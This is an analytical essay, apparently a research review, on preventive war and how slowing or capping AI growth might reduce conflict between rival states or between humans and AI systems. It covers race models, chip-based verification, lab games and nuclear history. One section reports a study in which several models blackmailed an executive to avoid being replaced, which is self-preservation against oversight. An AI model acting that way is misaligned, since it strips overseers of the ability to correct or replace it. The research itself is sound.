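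Michael Mazarr, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, doubts that the threat is credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He adds that neither would know when to attack, because intelligence about a rival's progress is unreliable and no obvious threshold separates acceptable systems from dangerous ones. A state might also hurry, hoping to become strong enough to prevent an attack before its rival noticed. He fears that each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misreading could start a war.

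These objections are strongest against large physical attacks. Covert sabotage requires less certainty and carries less risk, so states may well attempt it. But it is hard to deter a rival with an attack it may mistake for an ordinary technical fault. Debs and Monteiro's argument about secret arming also implies that states will not attack in time to stop growth they can't see. A danger specific to AI is that corrupting a powerful system's training could make it less predictable, and so harder for its developers to control.

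### Would states go to war over AI?

Rendall and colleagues warn that a state racing to build superintelligence could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the technology. They take the possibility of preventive war seriously but give several reasons to doubt that states would start one. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. They may also be unable to eliminate a rival's programme, since nobody knows whether cyberattacks would be enough. Both leading countries also have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless.

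Some of these reasons may not last. Leaders would find it harder to dismiss the danger if a rival's AI systems were visibly making each other more capable, and Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely then. They add that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so competition over AI could also turn a crisis there into a war that neither side had planned as a preventive attack.

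Nuclear deterrence is a more durable reason for doubt, but only as long as AI cannot undermine it. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence work. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts. They reply that even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could make states quicker to fire in a crisis.

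They also question whether the two countries are racing at all. China doesn't appear to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. The United States has repeatedly relaxed its export controls on advanced chips, which suggests that it isn't fully committed to a race either. Much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies, which benefit from looser regulation. But China might start to race if it came to believe that the United States was racing. An American slowdown could therefore help by giving China evidence against that belief, a benefit that the one-off race model leaves out.

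### Promises of restraint

A leading state could try to reassure its rivals without giving up its lead by promising not to use superior AI against them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to making this promise credible. The "power shift problem" is that the state may disregard its promise once it has become overwhelmingly strong. The "type shift problem" is that the state's leaders, or their intentions, may change once dominance is within reach.

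A state can show resolve before a war by spending money on mobilising its troops, because a state that didn't intend to fight would be less willing to spend it. A growing state can't use the same method to show that it will be restrained once it is stronger. An aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack while it grows, so it would willingly spend the same amount and exploit its power later.

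A penalty is more useful if it applies only when a state breaks its promise. The penalty could be damage to the state's reputation, though a state that dominated all the others might not care. Patell and Guest suggest keeping a large number of American AI chips in another country, where Americans could use them remotely but the host could destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The right penalty is hard to set because a sum that seems enormous today could be trivial to a country made rich by AI. The United States might also recover the chips by force.

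Stronger guarantees could include weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The United States would have to prove that the mechanism worked, that nobody could deceive it, and that most of the US arsenal had the same restriction. Nearer-term measures include giving Congress more control over the use of force and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave. None of these would be enough by itself. But if rivals doubt that the United States will gain such an advantage, or that it would want to abuse it, a modest increase in their confidence might prevent an attack.

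Mazarr proposes combining such restraint with defences against attack. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other's progress closely, and spread out and protect their data centres. Each would also keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. The proposal would make war less attractive without slowing AI, so it would not directly address the shift in power between humans and AI systems.

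It also relies on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will emerge through many small, uneven steps, with practical advantages taking years to appear. No single moment would then offer complete dominance, so there would be less reason for a sudden attack. This is the argument for smoothing, except that Mazarr expects the growth to be smooth without a policy. If AI research accelerates as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, his argument fails. Even if he is right about the pace, Krainin's work shows that a gradual shift in power can give patient states a reason to fight if the shift is large enough.

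### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race, partly for safety reasons. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country far enough ahead could give up some of its lead to make its systems safe, whereas one just ahead of its rival would have to hurry. The country with the larger lead could then use its strength to negotiate international safety rules. Aschenbrenner also feared that an authoritarian government with superintelligence could make its rule permanent.

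The race model supports part of this argument. The larger the Frontrunner's lead, the lower the C at which it will pause even if its rival races. But a larger lead also makes the Laggard less willing to pause. With a lead of 0.2 and a C of 2.5, the Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races. The Laggard then has about a 38% chance of winning, and therefore about a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe. That is much lower than the 15% risk if both raced, but higher than the zero risk if both paused.

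Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to wait while the United States gains a decisive advantage. A lead large enough to allow time for safety work may also be large enough to provoke preventive sabotage or war. They add that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator in America as well as one abroad, and that a government determined to win might never use its lead for safety. Aschenbrenner's case is stronger if the leader can stay far enough ahead to be cautious without appearing ready to dominate everybody else. Nobody knows whether such a lead is possible, or how a government would recognise it.

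### What a shared limit would need

If all the leading developers accepted a limit and could check on one another, they would avoid the disadvantages of pausing alone. Scher and colleagues have drafted an international agreement meant to make this possible. The United States and China would lead it, form its first Executive Council, and press other countries to join.

The agreement would ban the use of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train an AI system, and require approval and monitoring for training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ceiling is low by recent standards, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows at what scale AI becomes dangerous.

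Governments would enforce the limit mainly by controlling chips. Nobody could assemble more computing power outside monitored facilities than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, those chips would need roughly two years to reach the banned amount of computation and a week to reach the amount that requires monitoring. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track because few factories can make them. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips to check whether their owners were training new systems or only running old ones.

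Chips could enforce some restrictions themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that estimate their location from the delay of signals from several known places and shut down in a forbidden country. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would go further by building limits on the development of certain AI capabilities into the hardware. A rival would then have to trust the chip instead of its owner. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that proponents of these guarantees also see them as a way to preserve a balance of power when one country would otherwise pull far ahead. But the technology may take several years to develop, and an AI system without obviously threatening abilities could still help its owner invent weapons.

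Hardware guarantees would not replace inspections. Scher and colleagues point out that an owner could decline to install the required software, and that inspectors cannot check a chip if they don't know where it is. Any limit requires proof that known chips comply and that there are no large secret collections of chips. The absence of secret collections is particularly hard to prove, and becomes harder to prove as more chips spread around the world.

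Better methods could also undermine a limit on computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After about 15 months at that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 without breaking the ban. After just over four years, a training run too small to need approval could achieve what a run at the ceiling achieves today. A fixed limit on computing would therefore slow the growth of AI capabilities but not stop it.

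For this reason, the agreement would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think governments could monitor compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Such monitoring is much less certain than counting chips, since a new method may exist only in a few people's heads, and it would give governments more power over scientists. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse the agreement's powers, but think uncontrolled superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

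Verification can also increase risk if it reveals how advanced a rival is. In an earlier race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which Roussel and colleagues mention, this knowledge makes disaster more likely because it tempts developers to cut back on safety. It would therefore be safer for inspectors to report whether a project complies than how advanced it is. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could one day do this without revealing anything else.

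If a country refused to comply, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions but could go on to disrupt its AI projects. The agreement depends on a threat similar to the sabotage Hendrycks and colleagues describe, but with agreed rules about what would trigger it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lacked the political will for such a deal at the time of writing, and suggest starting with transparency measures.

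The agreement would also let countries keep their chips so that people could go on using existing AI. This shortens the time a country would need to build superintelligence after breaking the agreement. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give other countries time to respond. If countries keep their chips, the others might have to decide quickly, on uncertain evidence, whether to attack before power shifted against them.

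## Experiments with people and with AI models

Researchers have tested the preventive motive with games in which one player grows stronger between rounds and the other can fight before that happens. People do fight more often where bargaining models predict war, but much less consistently than the models imply. The case for slower AI growth depends on a more specific result, that people fight less when power shifts by a smaller amount, or by the same amount in more and smaller steps. Few experiments have tested anything close to this.

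### A chance to fight before the odds change

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had 470 students in Nanjing play versions of a two-stage game. In each stage the rising player, A, offers the declining player, B, some part of 10 tokens. B can accept or fight for all 20 tokens, and fighting costs each player 5 tokens. B has an 80% chance of winning a fight in the first stage and a 30% chance in the second. A fight in either stage ends the game and cancels anything B has already accepted.

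B expects 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens from fighting at once. A can offer at most 10 in the first stage and has no reason to offer more in the second, when a fight would be worth only 1 token to B. So B should always fight. In another version, B starts with a 70% chance of winning, which makes fighting worth 9 tokens, so an offer of 9 should always prevent a fight.

Most of the students played 20 rounds with a new partner each time. The table shows how often B fought in the first stage.

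| Version of the game | Prediction | B fights | B fights when offered all 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's chance falls from 80% to 30% | War | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| B's chance falls from 70% to 30% | Peace | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| 80% to 30%, and A can bind itself to its second offer | Peace | 44.3% | – |
| 80% to 30%, after two minutes of online chat | War | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| 80% to 30%, same partner for all 20 rounds | War | 37.4% | 32.5% |
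| 80% to 30%, fighting costs 9 | Peace | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| 80% to 30%, fighting costs 1 | War | 71.8% | 65.2% |

The first two rows show that people fight less when an early war offers them less. They don't show how people would react to a rival that rose less far, so they aren't direct support for smaller shifts. Abbink and colleagues changed only B's starting odds, which is why B's chance falls by 50 percentage points in one version and 40 in the other. Their condition for war depends on those odds and the cost of fighting, not on how far B's chance falls afterwards, provided it ends below one half. If B's chance had fallen only from 80% to 45%, an immediate fight would still have been worth 11 tokens and peace at most 10.

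The evidence on the cost of fighting is clearer. In the last two rows, the shift stays at 50 points and only the losses from war change. When fighting cost 9 tokens, rising players learned to offer all 10 in the first stage, and early fights had almost disappeared by the later rounds. When it cost 1 token, B fought in most rounds even after an offer of 10. This fits Powell's condition that the danger depends on how large a shift is relative to what fighting destroys.

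The games also support the idea that a promise from a player who will soon be stronger is worth little. Before B chose, A announced what it planned to offer in the second stage, and these announcements had no detectable effect on B's decision. B fought less often when the computer forced A to keep to the plan. But A still promised less than the necessary 11 tokens in 42% of cases, and B fought after 60% of those offers. B also fought after 32% of the offers that were high enough. B received the whole benefit of the binding promises, and A earned no more than before, although a rising side ought to gain from being able to bind itself.

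Talking reduced fighting more than the ability to make binding offers did. After a chat, many pairs agreed on 5 tokens in each stage. B takes a risk by accepting such a deal, because A can keep everything in the second stage. B rejected 66% of first offers of 5 tokens without a chat and 31% with one. Playing with the same partner throughout also reduced fighting, probably because A could lose by cheating. That protection would be weaker between humans and AI systems if the first war left one side unable to fight again.

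The students had little to lose. In the basic version, a player who accepted 10 tokens instead of fighting for an expected 11 gave up one token on average, worth about 3 US cents. Fighting was also a gamble between winning 15 tokens and losing 5, so a cautious player might well prefer a certain 10. Moreover, 10 tokens was half of the total, and many people accept an even split because it seems fair. Abbink and colleagues found signs of this in the version with expensive fighting, where B often rejected offers that were better than war but less than half of the total. An AI system might not share that sense of fairness, so it is hard to say whether a real conflict would follow the students' behaviour or the theory more closely.

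### When the future matters more

The Nanjing game ends after two stages. Powell's and Krainin's models have no final period. In these models, the preventive motive grows as the sides give more weight to the future. Tingley tested a version of that prediction in 2009 with 72 students in the United States, in *The Dark Side of the Future*.

In Tingley's game, A and B divide a prize worth 1 in every period. After each period, the game continues with a probability that both players know. A has a 30% chance of winning a fight in the first period and a 70% chance in every later one. A fight costs each player 0.2, and the winner then receives the whole prize in each remaining period. This game is closer to Powell's model than the Nanjing game is, because B's later odds affect what A can credibly offer.

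The chance of another period was 70% for half the students and 30% for the other half. At 70%, fighting in the first period is worth about 2.13 to B and peace is worth at most 1.56, so B should fight. At 30%, fighting is worth 0.80 and peace up to 1.07, so A can prevent a fight by offering about 0.73 of the first prize.

Each student played everyone else in the session once and then repeated the series. The first time through, the two groups rejected nearly the same share of first-period offers, 54% with the longer expected future and 55% with the shorter one. In the repetition, the shares were 63% and 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was wider and statistically significant for generous offers of at least 0.7, of which B rejected 61% with the longer future and 35% with the shorter one.

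Experienced players became more willing to fight when a longer future was at stake, as the theory predicts. (In most experiments on cooperation, a longer future makes people more peaceful, because they can punish a partner who cheats.) But they often made mistakes. With the longer future, B accepted more than a third of offers, even though accepting meant giving up more than a quarter of what it could expect from fighting. With the shorter future, B rejected many offers that were good enough.

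Tingley always raised A's chance of winning from 30% to 70% in a single step. The experiment therefore supports Krainin's point about patience but not the claim that slower or smaller shifts are safer. Tingley suggested that later work vary the size of the shift.

*Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) describes laboratory games designed to separate the effects of the commitment problem from those of private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or intentions that the other does not. The commitment problem sharply increased fighting. When power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference. For AI, this is a reason to worry about shifting power even if humans become good at measuring what AI systems can do.

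### A slow shift on fixed terms

Power does shift gradually in a more recent game, *War and Peace* (Jiang, Villeval and colleagues, 2025), which paired 296 students in Jinan for 21 periods. Player A begins with a strength of 0.2 and player B with 0.8, and each period 0.03 passes from B to A until their strengths are reversed. The players cannot make offers. In each period, each player either accepts an even split of the prize or challenges it. If either challenges, a tenth of that period's prize disappears, the players divide the rest in proportion to their strength, and any challenger pays a further 1% of the prize.

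A player who cares only about money should challenge whenever its strength is above about 0.57. B should therefore challenge in the first eight periods and A in the last eight, which would produce conflict in 76% of all periods. With a prize of constant size, the students fought in 68% of periods, so spreading the change in strength over twenty small steps was not enough to prevent conflict.

This is not a strong objection to smoothing, though, because the game's rules remove what makes small steps safe in the bargaining models. In those models, a strong player receives a larger share without fighting. In the game, the only peaceful division is even, so the stronger player can get more only by challenging. A challenge also affects only the current period and does not stop A's rise, so B has no preventive motive in the strict sense. The game resembles a situation where power changes gradually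 but the terms between the two sides stay fixed. Slower AI growth might do little good if humans and AI systems had no way to revise their arrangements as power shifted.

Jiang and colleagues did vary how the prize changed over time, while keeping its total value the same.

| Size of the prize | Periods with conflict | B challenges in the first 8 periods | A challenges in the last 8 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
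| Shrinks from 30,000 to 10,000 tokens | 73.7% | 77.9% | 86.2% |
| Stays at 20,000 tokens | 67.8% | 67.8% | 89.5% |
| Grows from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens | 58.4% | 55.0% | 75.0% |

Standard theory predicts the same rate of conflict in all three cases. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to reciprocity, arguing that when the prize is growing, B has less to gain from challenging early and more to lose if A later takes revenge. The first period did seem to affect later ones. Pairs that fought in the first period fought in 78% of later periods, compared with 38% for pairs that began peacefully, although some of this difference must reflect the kind of people in each pair.

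A slowdown in AI could be less effective for the same reason if it delayed economic benefits as well as the growth of AI power, because the two sides would have less to look forward to. The experiment offers some support for slowing the abilities that matter most in a conflict while letting useful applications spread, if developers can separate the two.

In another game, by Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), players gain power by stockpiling weapons, not through changes the experimenters make to the odds. Mutually beneficial trade made confrontation less likely but did not necessarily stop the arms race. This fits the earlier argument that trade with AI systems could make peace more valuable without stopping the shift in power. Players also deterred each other better when neither could see the other's weapons stockpile. This suggests that more transparency is not always safer, though the game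 concerns attack and deterrence more than long-term decline.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have kept the starting and final odds the same and varied only the number of steps between them. Few experiments have studied power that shifts over time. Jiang and colleagues could name only three earlier ones, and one of those was about influence in networks.

A small change to Tingley's game would be enough for the test. The table below gives the predictions if there is a 70% chance of another period and A still makes all the offers.

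| How A's chance of winning changes | Most B can get in peace | B's payoff from fighting now |
|---|---|---|
| From 30% to 70% in one step | 1.56 | 2.13 |
| From 30% to 70% in two equal steps | 2.03 | 2.13 |
| From 30% to 70% in four equal steps | 2.26 | 2.13 |
| From 30% to 40%, then no further | 2.26 | 2.13 |

B should fight if the change comes in one step or two, and accept a good enough offer if it comes in four. The ceiling in the last row should work as well as the four steps. Comparing the first row with the third would test smoothing and slowing together, since each extra step also takes another period. To separate the two, an experimenter could keep A's chance at 30% for four periods and then raise it to 70% in the fifth, so that A reached 70% at the same time as it does in four steps. Judging by the existing results, the rate of fighting would not drop from 100% to zero, so the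 experiment would need enough students to detect a modest difference.

Dong and Huang, two of the three researchers behind the Nanjing games, have since planned an experiment with three sizes of shift, *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War* (2026). B starts with a 60% chance of winning, which falls to 50%, 40% or 30% in the second stage. The registry entry, from March 2026, lists a target of 360 participants for March and April 2026 and contains no results.

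Even a clear result would not isolate the effect of the shift's size, because the total prize and the cost of fighting rise with it. In *Pre-Analysis Plan* (Dong and Huang, 2026), the prize goes from 30 to 40 to 50 points and the cost from 8 to 9 to 15. Dong and Huang expect war only with the middle shift. With the largest shift, fighting at the start is worth 0.6 × 50 − 15 = 15 points to B, and A can offer up to 20 in the first stage. With the middle shift, fighting is also worth 15, but A can offer only 13.

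Unlike the other games described here, theirs lets B give up 2 points in some versions to improve its odds in a later fight, which Dong and Huang compare to imposing economic sanctions. With the largest shift, this raises B's chance of winning in the second stage from 30% to 70%. They predict that the threat alone will bring B 3 more points, because A will offer more to avoid it. That result would be some evidence that a declining side can get better terms when it can restrain its rival without going to war. Humans who could reliably slow AI growth, but had not yet done so, would be in a similar position.

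Researchers have also not used laboratory games to test Fearon's case in which concessions shift power. Abbink and colleagues expect more fighting there, because an offer that is too small would both disappoint B and make A stronger. Fearon's model predicts no fighting as long as each concession is small enough. This disagreement matters for how much access and autonomy humans can safely grant AI systems.

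### Language models in the place of a national leader

Tests of AI models are cheaper to run than games with students, and they test the kind of system that might one day be a party to the conflict. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small language model made by OpenAI, to play the leader of a nuclear-armed country and answer on a scale from 0 to 100 whether to order an invasion. He wrote five scenarios, modelled on wars and crises of this century, and varied seven facts in each, such as the chance of a quick victory and the expected number of deaths. He ran each of the 640 combinations 100 times, which produced 64,000 answers.

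The average rating was 35, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50. Strong support at home raised the rating by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory by about 23. Military deaths, civilian deaths, economic losses and international condemnation each lowered it by much less. Of these four, condemnation had the largest effect and civilian deaths the smallest.

One of the seven facts resembles the preventive motive. Chupilkin told the model either that its window of opportunity would close soon or that it would stay open for a year. The closing window made a detectable difference in only two of the five scenarios, one about a breakaway island and one that Chupilkin labels pre-emptive. In Levy's terms the second is preventive, because the target country may be rebuilding weapons of mass destruction but is not about to attack.

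Chupilkin repeated the test with four other models. The larger ones, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave the closing window more weight. This could mean that more capable models respond more strongly to a preventive motive, which would fit Goldstein's view that the danger comes from systems that plan ahead. But two models are too few to show a trend, and their answers otherwise differed widely. GPT-4o's average rating was 2, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 39. Strangely, Claude was also less willing to invade when victory was likely. All five models are several generations old, and newer ones may answer differently.

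More important, the model rates an option on a scale rather than making a decision. It has nothing at stake, faces no opponent who might make an offer, and is not told how much weaker its country would become. Its answer may mainly reflect what people have written about similar wars. The results are more useful for judging what advice a government might get from a language model than for predicting how an AI system would act on its own behalf. In other studies, models played entire war games against each other. Chupilkin writes that the main finding of these studies is that models often escalate and behave less predictably than humans, but adds that such complex games make it hard to tell which factor caused a decision.

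### Models that expect to be replaced

An AI system that expects its developer to replace it is a declining side in the sense discussed earlier, and testers can create that situation directly. In *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, Anthropic placed 16 leading models from several companies in simulated businesses, gave them harmless tasks and let them read and send email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Several models blackmailed him in most runs to stop the replacement. They almost never did so in a comparison where the model faced neither replacement nor a conflict between its goal and the company's plans.

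Some models resorted to blackmail even when the scenario described a successor with the same goals. If more powerful systems behaved the same way, humans could not remove an AI system's motive to act early just by promising that its work would continue.

The scenario was artificial, however. Anthropic deliberately left the model few harmless ways to prevent its replacement and put the compromising information where the model would find it. Claude behaved worse when it said it believed the situation was real than when it said it was in a test, so the measured rates depend partly on how convincing a scenario is. At the time, Anthropic reported no evidence of such behaviour in actual use. A high rate of blackmail in these conditions shows that a model can act to forestall its replacement, but it doesn't measure how often a model would do so in other conditions.

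The model also had nothing to bargain with, and the executive did not offer it a slower transition, a smaller role or any other compensation. It faced one complete loss on a fixed date. To test the argument about slower shifts, researchers would have to vary whether the system loses its position at once or over several months, whether it keeps anything afterwards, and whether it can trust the offer. They could also have language models play Tingley's game thousands of times, with different numbers of steps, at far lower cost than with students. The models' choices would still be moves in a game, but they would at least show whether models respond to the speed of a decline or only to the prospect of one.

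## The historical record: power shifts, nuclear programmes and arms limits

The balance of power between states has shifted by different amounts and at different speeds, so history allows comparisons that nobody has yet made in a laboratory. But leaders rarely record how large a shift they expect, and most wars have several causes. Statistical studies suggest that expected shifts make war more likely, though perhaps not by much. Cases in which states attacked a rival's weapons programme or agreed to limit their own weapons are fewer, but more directly relevant to slowing and capping AI capabilities.

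### How fast the great powers rose and fell

Powell compared his condition with data on the great powers from 1816 to 1990. According to Krainin, Powell found that the largest one-year shift in power between two of them was 6.8%, between Britain and Russia in 1925–26. Only 0.73% of pairs not at war with each other shifted by more than 5% in a year. If these percentages are read as points in the chance of winning, even the largest shift would make war between patient sides certain only if the war destroyed less than about 6.4% of the benefits. Powell concludes that economic growth is too slow to cause preventive war.

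The record may partly reflect unusual events that year. A general strike and a long coal dispute cut British steel output by about half in 1926, and standard indices of national power count steel production and energy use. If Powell's figures rest on such an index, part of the shift came from a fall in output that both governments could expect to be temporary.

Krainin disagrees, because small yearly shifts can add up. If A's chance of winning rises by 2 points a year for 15 years, from 20% to 50%, and the yearly discount factor is 0.99, Powell's condition makes war certain only if fighting would destroy less than about 1.7% of the benefits. Krainin's condition raises that threshold to about 18.7%. On his view, economic growth can cause a preventive war even though no single year of growth could. The data can't settle this disagreement, because it depends on how patient leaders are.

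Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, agrees with Powell that economic growth rarely produces large, rapid shifts in power. If he and Debs are right that most such shifts come from military investment, AI is better compared to a weapons programme than to a slowly growing economy.

### Do expected shifts lead to war?

Testing the preventive motive requires a measure of what leaders expected, but most data sets record only what happened. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to predict future power and used its predictions in place of leaders' expectations. They found that when a state's expected future chance of winning a war rises, another state becomes more likely to start a war against it. This matches the theory's prediction, although the model's forecasts may differ from what leaders believed at the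 time.

*Relax, Tensors Are Here* (2015) describes a similar finding by Gartzke and Westerwinter that expected changes in capabilities made the outbreak of war more likely. Similar interests between states made it much less likely, which fits Goldstein's decision to limit his argument to AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. But the paper points out that Gartzke and Westerwinter's estimates treat each pair of states as independent of the others. When Germany rearmed in the 1930s, its position improved against Britain, France and Poland at the same time. Counting these three shifts as separate pieces of evidence makes a result look more certain than it is.

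The effect may also be small. In *Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online textbook, Williams used data from 1816 to 2010 on pairs of states that were close together or included a major power. He scored each pair by how much the ratio of their capabilities would change in the following year. Pairs facing larger shifts were more likely to begin a militarised dispute, a category that includes threats and shows of force as well as fighting. The relationship was statistically significant, but Williams calls the practical difference negligible.

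This result is less damaging to the theory than it seems, because most of the shifts were tiny. If two states start out equal and their chances of winning match their shares of combined strength, the average score of 0.08 means that one state's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52%. Powell's condition doesn't predict a war over a 2-point shift unless the states would lose almost nothing by fighting. Shifts of 20 or 30 points are too rare in such data to show up in an average.

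Another problem with Williams's test is that it measures the shift in power after a dispute began. A dispute can lead a state to rearm, so part of the relationship may exist because conflict causes shifts in power.

Williford and Atkinson (2020), in *A Bayesian Forecasting Model of International Conflict*, found no clear effect of recent power shifts on disputes in the Western Hemisphere. They fitted their model to 510 yearly observations from before 1990, half of which included a new dispute. They estimated that a large change in the balance of power (two standard deviations) multiplied the odds of a dispute by about 1.13, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 1.86. A comparable increase in the number of earlier disputes multiplied the odds by about 12. Their measure covers past changes in power, not changes that leaders expected, so it doesn't directly test the preventive motive. Still, the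 results suggest that a history of conflict is a much better warning sign than a power shift alone.

Many power shifts have passed peacefully. Levy mentions that Britain let the United States overtake it in the late nineteenth century, and that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from getting nuclear weapons. Russia declined relative to Germany in the 1870s and 1880s without attacking it, yet Germany went to war in 1914 partly out of fear of Russian growth.

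*When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* attributes such differences to the declining state's military strategy, and compares this explanation with three others across twelve great-power shifts between 1860 and 1945. On this account, a declining state will probably fight if it plans a war of manoeuvre, but not if it plans a war of attrition. The argument is compatible with Powell's condition if leaders expect a war of manoeuvre to be short, with few losses.

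Kim and Morrow argued in 1992 that no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. In their view, the great wars began as small ones that other powers joined. Expecting a war to stay limited may therefore be as dangerous as a rival's rapid growth.

Historians can also find a preventive motive in many wars after the fact. *Putin's Preventive War* applies the idea to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and China's 1950 intervention in Korea. Both wars have other plausible explanations, so lists of preventive wars are weak evidence of how often the motive was decisive.

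### Iraq: a feared jump and a false suspicion

A state's first nuclear weapon can change its position in a single step, so nuclear programmes are a closer comparison for a jump in AI power. Research summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative found that the risk of attack rises as a state gets closer to a bomb and drops sharply once it has one. Delay can therefore be dangerous if it leaves a programme just short of success for years.

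In *Unfair fights*, Schub (2017) studied rivals pursuing nuclear weapons and found that the risk of preventive conflict was greatest where a dominant power faced a conventionally weak but rising state. He thinks the approach to parity is not especially risky, though many scholars regard it as the dangerous moment. If the same holds for AI, humans would be most inclined to attack while they were still far stronger.

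Attacks on nuclear programmes are nevertheless rare. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Most happened during wars. Before 2025, the political science site Good Authority could name only two peacetime strikes, both by Israel against states it had previously fought: Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found that past violent conflict made states significantly more likely to attack a nuclear programme or seriously consider it. Other researchers reproduced the estimate from the same data and code.

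In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israeli leaders feared it would give Iraq plutonium for a bomb. They also thought bombing it after it started up could spread radioactive material over Baghdad, which gave them a reason to attack early.

More recent evidence suggests that Israel misjudged the purpose of Iraq's Osirak reactor when it attacked it in 1981. According to an analysis published by the Belfer Center at Harvard, Iraq intended to use Osirak to gain know-how it would need if it later acquired a reactor better suited to making plutonium. The attack led Iraq to pursue nuclear weapons with far more focus and determination. By the time the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the programme, Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb.

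The strike gave Israel time, but Iraq then put much of its new effort into enriching uranium in secret, which was harder to find and bomb than a reactor. Levy notes that the value of a preventive strike depends on how soon the target can rebuild. Osirak shows that the target may also rebuild in a different form. An attack on a large AI data centre could similarly push developers towards smaller, hidden ones. It is hard to know how fast Iraq would have moved without the attack, since it was also at war with Iran. The long hostility between Israel and Iraq explains much of the decision to strike, and an Israeli election three weeks later may have affected the timing.

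After 1991, United Nations inspectors dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme, and sanctions made it hard to rebuild. These measures were in effect a strict cap, and Iraq did not exceed it. But Iraq obstructed the inspectors, who left in 1998 and did not return until late 2002. In March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

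The invasion of Iraq is Debs and Monteiro's main example of war on a false suspicion, but critics dispute how well it fits. In a discussion on Political Violence at a Glance, one commenter cites the political scientist David Lake's objection that everyone in the Bush administration was convinced Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction, so the administration was not uncertain. Another points to reports that the CIA told the president and his advisers before the war that Iraq had no such weapons. A third notes that some senior officials had urged President Clinton to attack Iraq in the late 1990s. Some leaders may therefore have wanted the war for other reasons and used the suspected weapons to justify it.

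All of these accounts weaken the hope that inspections alone can prevent an attack. Inspections reassure leaders who are unsure, but do less for those who have already made up their minds. A possible shift in power can also be dangerous even if it is unlikely. In *Preventive war and sovereign debt*, which adds borrowing to the standard bargaining model, the most dangerous shifts are less probable but more extreme. An Iraqi bomb was a possible shift of this kind, as is a sudden leap in AI power.

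### Iran: a cap that gave more warning

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The main aim was to lengthen Iran's "breakout time", the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated that the deal would extend this from two or three months to at least a year.

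A nuclear weapon usually requires uranium enriched to about 90%. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to 3.67% enrichment and a 300-kilogram stockpile of enriched uranium for fifteen years. Iran also had to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000, and give inspectors much greater access. The deal capped the programme but did not end it, since Iran could keep enriching uranium and its scientists kept their knowledge.

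The United States withdrew from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed the limits in mid-2019.

| | Shortly before the deal | While both sides kept to it | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 20% until early 2014, then 5% | 3.67% | 60% |
| Enriched uranium | about 10,000 kg | at most 300 kg | over 9,000 kg, about 440 kg of it at 60% |
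| Breakout time, by US estimates | 2–3 months | about a year | about a week |

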